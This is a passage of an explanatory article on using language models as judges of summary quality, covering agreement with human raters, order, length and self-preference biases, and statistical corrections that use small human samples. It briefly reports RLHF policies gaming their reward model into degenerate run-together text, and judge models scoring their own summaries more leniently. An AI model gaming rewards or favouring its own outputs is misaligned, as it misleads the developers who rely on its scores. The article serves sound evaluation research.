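| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. With the simple prompt, however, it preferred PPO's summaries to DPO's, while people preferred DPO's. It gave DPO a win rate of 47%, which is below the 95% interval for the human win rate (52% to 64%, if the 272 responses were independent). With the concise prompt it gave DPO 54%, which is inside the interval.

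The simple prompt chose the wrong winner even though it agreed with people slightly more often than the concise prompt did, 70% of the time against 67%. This can happen because a win rate depends on whether the judge's mistakes cancel out. The figures for the simple prompt imply that in every 100 comparisons, GPT-4 chose PPO when a person chose DPO about 20.5 times, and did the reverse about 9.5 times. With the concise prompt, the disagreements were more frequent but more evenly divided, at about 18.5 and 14.5. A developer testing a judge should therefore compare both its win rates and its individual choices with people's.

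In all three tests, GPT-4 gave the PPO policy a higher win rate than people did, even with the concise prompt. The largest gap was against the supervised model, which PPO beat 68% of the time according to GPT-4 and 57% according to people. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have overestimated how much preference training had improved the summaries.

### A reproduction of the 2020 work with GPT-3.5 as judge

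In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated OpenAI's summarisation project with openly available models and published their code. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same Reddit posts and human comparisons, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries, in random order and with a prompt adapted from the DPO paper.

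As in 2020, win rates rose with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the references nearly 80% of the time, and both larger sizes did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B policy. OpenAI's 6.7B policy achieved about 70% with human raters, but the judges were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer policy is better.

Two of the 1B runs earned higher total rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Their policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, compared with 18 and 14 for OpenAI's final policies. Their rewards were higher even after the KL penalty, which at a weight of 0.05 subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points. When the researchers read some of the summaries, they found words run together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

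In this case, a judge that the policies had never trained against detected severe overoptimisation without any human votes. Reading a few samples would have revealed it too. It is much harder to tell whether a judge would detect a fall in the human win rate from 65% to 60%, since GPT-4's errors in the DPO study were about that large.

Huang and colleagues also measured how often their reward models chose the same summary as GPT-3.5. The two larger models agreed with it 73% and 77% of the time, but matched the human votes in the validation data only 67% and 69% of the time. Random mistakes in the human votes would lower the agreement with people. The reward models and GPT-3.5 may also share a bias that people don't have, in which case GPT-3.5 would miss some of the faults that a policy learns from its reward model. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which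 is worse than chance.

### Which features sway a judge unfairly?

*RPRA* (2026) lists the length of an answer, its style and its position in the prompt among the features that bias LLM judges.

Order bias is the easiest to deal with. Suppose a judge picks the first summary in 20% of pairs, whatever its quality, and prefers the developer's model in 70% of the rest. The model's win rate is 76% if its summary always comes first and 56% if it always comes second. Random order gives 66%, which favours neither model unfairly, but the votes decided by order still make the better model's lead look smaller. Judging every pair in both orders shows how often order decides the judge's choice.

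Huang and colleagues found that their policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-3.5, rose with the length of the summaries. They could not tell whether GPT-3.5 favoured length itself or the longer summaries were more useful, but the preference-trained policies still beat the supervised models among summaries of similar length.

Comparing summaries of similar length also changed the conclusion about reward whitening, a training technique that rescales the rewards in each batch. Policies trained with whitening had lower overall win rates and wrote shorter summaries, but at equal lengths they did about as well as policies trained without it. From the overall win rates alone, whitening would have seemed to make the summaries worse in ways other than length.

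The length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often the judge would choose the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. It comes from a regression like the one Stiennon and colleagues used.

The length-controlled win rate can differ from the win rate people would give, because people may also prefer longer summaries. Suppose a judge prefers a model's summaries 60% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.41, and length accounts for 0.30 of that. The length-controlled win rate is then about 53%. If people agree with the judge on everything else, but length adds 0.20 to their log odds, their win rate would be about 58%, which is lower than the judge's uncorrected figure and higher than the corrected one.

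Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, found that models can favour length much more when they write than when they judge. They asked models to write summaries that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's summaries nearly always got longer as the intended score rose (correlation 0.98). But when GPT-4o judged existing summaries, length and other features influenced its choices in nearly the same order of importance as they did people's (rank correlation 0.82).

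A judge may also favour its own writing. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five recent models score human-written summaries and each other's from 1 to 5. When no model judged itself, human summaries scored 0.49 points higher on faithfulness to the source than those by Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers included Claude's scores for its own summaries, the gap fell to 0.26.

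Claude was one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.23 it must have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other judges did. The same calculation gives about 1.0 for Qwen3.5, 0.55 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.3 for Kimi K2.5. Part of the difference may be general leniency, since a judge that gives every summary a high score will also give its own a high score. For coherence, GPT-5.4's scores for its own summaries turned a human lead of 0.02 into a deficit of 0.13. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a judge unrelated to either of the models it compares.

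### How well do current judges compare summaries?

Oh and colleagues compared language models' choices with human votes on pairs of Reddit summaries from the 2020 project, leaving out pairs that people called a tie. GPT-4o matched the human vote 78% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 72%, Llama 3.1 70B about 71%, and Mixtral 8x7B only 53%.

They also tried to improve two of the weaker judges by prompting each one about a feature it had weighed differently from people. On 200 pairs, agreement rose from 53% to 58% for one judge and from 65% to 66% for Mixtral. The standard error of each rate is about 3.5 points, so the gains are uncertain. Mixtral's 65% before the new prompt is also far above its 53% on the full set. That gap is too large to be chance, so Mixtral's agreement rate must depend heavily on which pairs were selected or on the details of the test.

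The summaries in Liu and colleagues' study were much harder to judge. The sources included very long Chinese texts, science articles, video presentations and European laws in 24 languages. Three crowd workers ranked each set of six summaries, one by a person and five by the models. The judges saw the same six summaries in random order and ranked them without knowing who had written them.

| Judge | Agreement with people on informativeness | Agreement with people on faithfulness |
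|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% |

Each figure is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the same summary as the majority of people. All five judges agreed with people less often on faithfulness than on informativeness, and even the best one disagreed on more than one pair in six.

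Over the whole study, people preferred the human-written summaries to each model's between 66% and 90% of the time, and the judges did so between 70% and 95% of the time. The judges therefore reached the right overall conclusion despite many disagreements on single pairs. But the differences were large, and a developer comparing two similar checkpoints couldn't count on the same result.

### Can a judge find false statements?

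LLM judges can be almost perfect at grading short factual answers. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human labels on 99% of a sample, and that three leading models all gave the same label to 98% of answers. Summaries are harder to judge, because the judge has to compare every statement with a source, and a statement can be misleading without plainly contradicting anything.

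*Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three language models as judges on several datasets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. It had each judge rate every summary three times and took the majority answer, because a judge's answers may vary. Llama 3.1 did very badly, DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as older programs built for this task, and Qwen 3 did clearly better. Newer and larger models were generally more accurate, but results differed so much between datasets that a judge that does well on news summaries, for example, may not do well on medical ones.

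*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports how often language-model judges err on single sentences. An annotator checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their sources, without seeing the judges' answers. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

An error rate of 10% is a serious problem when false statements are rare. Suppose 5% of one model's sentences are false and 10% of another's, and the judge mislabels 10% of the true sentences and 10% of the false ones. It will mark 14% of the first model's sentences as false and 18% of the second's. The second model makes false statements twice as often, but the judge's figures show an increase of less than a third. About two thirds of the sentences it marks as false in the first model's summaries are true.

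The annotator may be wrong in some of these disagreements. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a check in which people review every case where a language model's label differs from the original human label, and decide on a final one. This takes much less work than reviewing everything, but it can't find cases where the model and the original annotator gave the same wrong label.

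### How can a small human sample correct the judge?

A developer can have a language model judge compare pairs of summaries for thousands of posts and have people compare a few hundred of the same pairs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that neither set of votes is enough alone, because the human votes are too few for a precise result and collecting more of the judge's votes doesn't remove their bias.

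The simplest correction measures the judge's average error on the shared posts and removes it from the result for all posts:

corrected win rate = J_all + (H − J_shared)

J_all is the judge's win rate on all posts, J_shared is its win rate on the posts that people also judged, and H is the human win rate on those shared posts.

Suppose the judge gives a new model a 62% win rate on 5,000 posts. On 500 of them, chosen at random, it gives 63% and people give 57%. The judge's win rate is 6 points too high there, so the corrected win rate on all 5,000 is 56%. The correction works even if the judge has a strong bias, because the bias shifts its win rates on the 500 posts and on all 5,000 by about the same amount and so cancels out.

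The same formula can include a weight, λ:

corrected win rate = H + λ · (J_all − J_shared)

In this form, the developer starts from the human result and uses the judge to check whether the 500 posts were typical. The judge gave the model 1 point more on those posts than on all 5,000, which suggests that the posts slightly favoured the model. With a λ of 1, the formula subtracts the whole point and gives 56% again. With a λ of 0.4, it subtracts 0.4 points and gives 56.6%. With a λ of 0, it ignores the judge and gives the human result unchanged.

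The less closely the judge's votes track the human votes, the smaller λ should be. The best value is the covariance of the human and machine votes divided by the variance of the machine votes, and developers can estimate it from the posts that both humans and the judge voted on.

Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and others (2023) and the tuning of the weight to their 2024 follow-up. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already used a similar estimator in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) to combine human ratings with automatic metrics such as ROUGE. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric and ratings has a lower worst-case variance.

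The shared posts must be a random sample. If people judge only the pairs on which the judge seemed unsure, its average error on those pairs may be very different from its error elsewhere. The judge also has to compare many more posts than people do. If it compares only twice as many, half the possible gain in precision is lost.

### How many human votes does the correction save?

Suppose that people and the judge each give both models half their votes, and that the judge has compared so many posts that J_all is practically exact. Each human vote is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. If a is the rate at which the judge agrees with a person, the correlation between their votes is:

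ρ = 2a − 1

With the best weight, which here equals ρ, the variance per human vote is 0.25 × (1 − ρ²). With a weight of 1, it is the variance of the difference between the two votes. That difference is 0 when they agree and ±1 when they don't, so its variance is 1 − a.

The last column of the table shows how many human votes would give the same precision as 780 uncorrected ones, the number needed to detect a 55% win rate.

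| Agreement | Correlation | Variance with a weight of 1 | Variance with the best weight | Human votes instead of 780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 749 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 655 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 585 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 398 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 148 |

With 70% agreement, the best weight reduces the variance by only 16%, which saves about 8 of the 52 hours of human work at four minutes per comparison. The unweighted correction is worse than using the human votes alone at this level, because its variance is 0.30 instead of 0.25, and it helps only above 75% agreement. With 85% agreement, the best weight saves about half of the human votes.

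At the agreement rates in the DPO study, GPT-4 would save few human votes. In the comparison between DPO and PPO, after allowing for the uneven split of votes, it would have saved about 11% of them with the concise prompt and 17% with the simple one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4 picked the wrong winner with the simple prompt, but the correction removes that bias, and precision depends only on how well its votes correlate with people's. The 78% agreement that Oh and colleagues found for GPT-4o would save about a third of the human votes if those votes were evenly split.

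No judge can reach the last row of the table when the raters disagree with each other. In the 2020 evaluations two raters agreed 73% of the time, which means a correlation of 0.46 between their votes if the votes are evenly split. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of readers would choose each summary could reduce the variance by only 46%. The rest comes from differences between individual raters, which the judge can't predict from the summaries.

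Chaganty and colleagues describe both limits in one formula. The number of human votes needed without the metric, divided by the number needed with it, is:

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

In this formula, ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many raters, and γ is the ratio of the disagreement between raters to the real differences between summaries. The measured γ for the overall quality of news summaries was 1.0, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the cost. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would have saved 12.5%.

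In tests with more than 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, they actually saved between 7% and 13%. Their metrics measured word overlap or the similarity of sentence vectors, and a good LLM judge should do better. More consistent ratings would also help. When workers corrected a summary and the researchers counted the changes, γ fell to 0.36, low enough for a perfect metric to cut the number of judgements by almost three quarters. Each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, so using fewer judgements would not necessarily save money.

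Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the strongest models are usually in this position, because no better model exists to act as judge. In the paper's experiments, the reductions were even smaller.

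A correction measured on one model also can't be reused for another. With the concise prompt, GPT-4's win rate was 11 points too low for the supervised model but 4 points too low for DPO. Adding the supervised model's 11 points to DPO's 54% would give 65%, which is further from the human 58% than the uncorrected figure. So each new comparison needs its own human votes, and a policy may need new votes after further training.

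The corrected win rate also reflects the raters' mistakes, because it estimates how people would have voted on all the posts. If the raters overlook invented facts, the correction will cancel any penalty the judge applied for them. A developer who cares most about accuracy should use the saved hours to give the remaining raters time to check every statement against the source.
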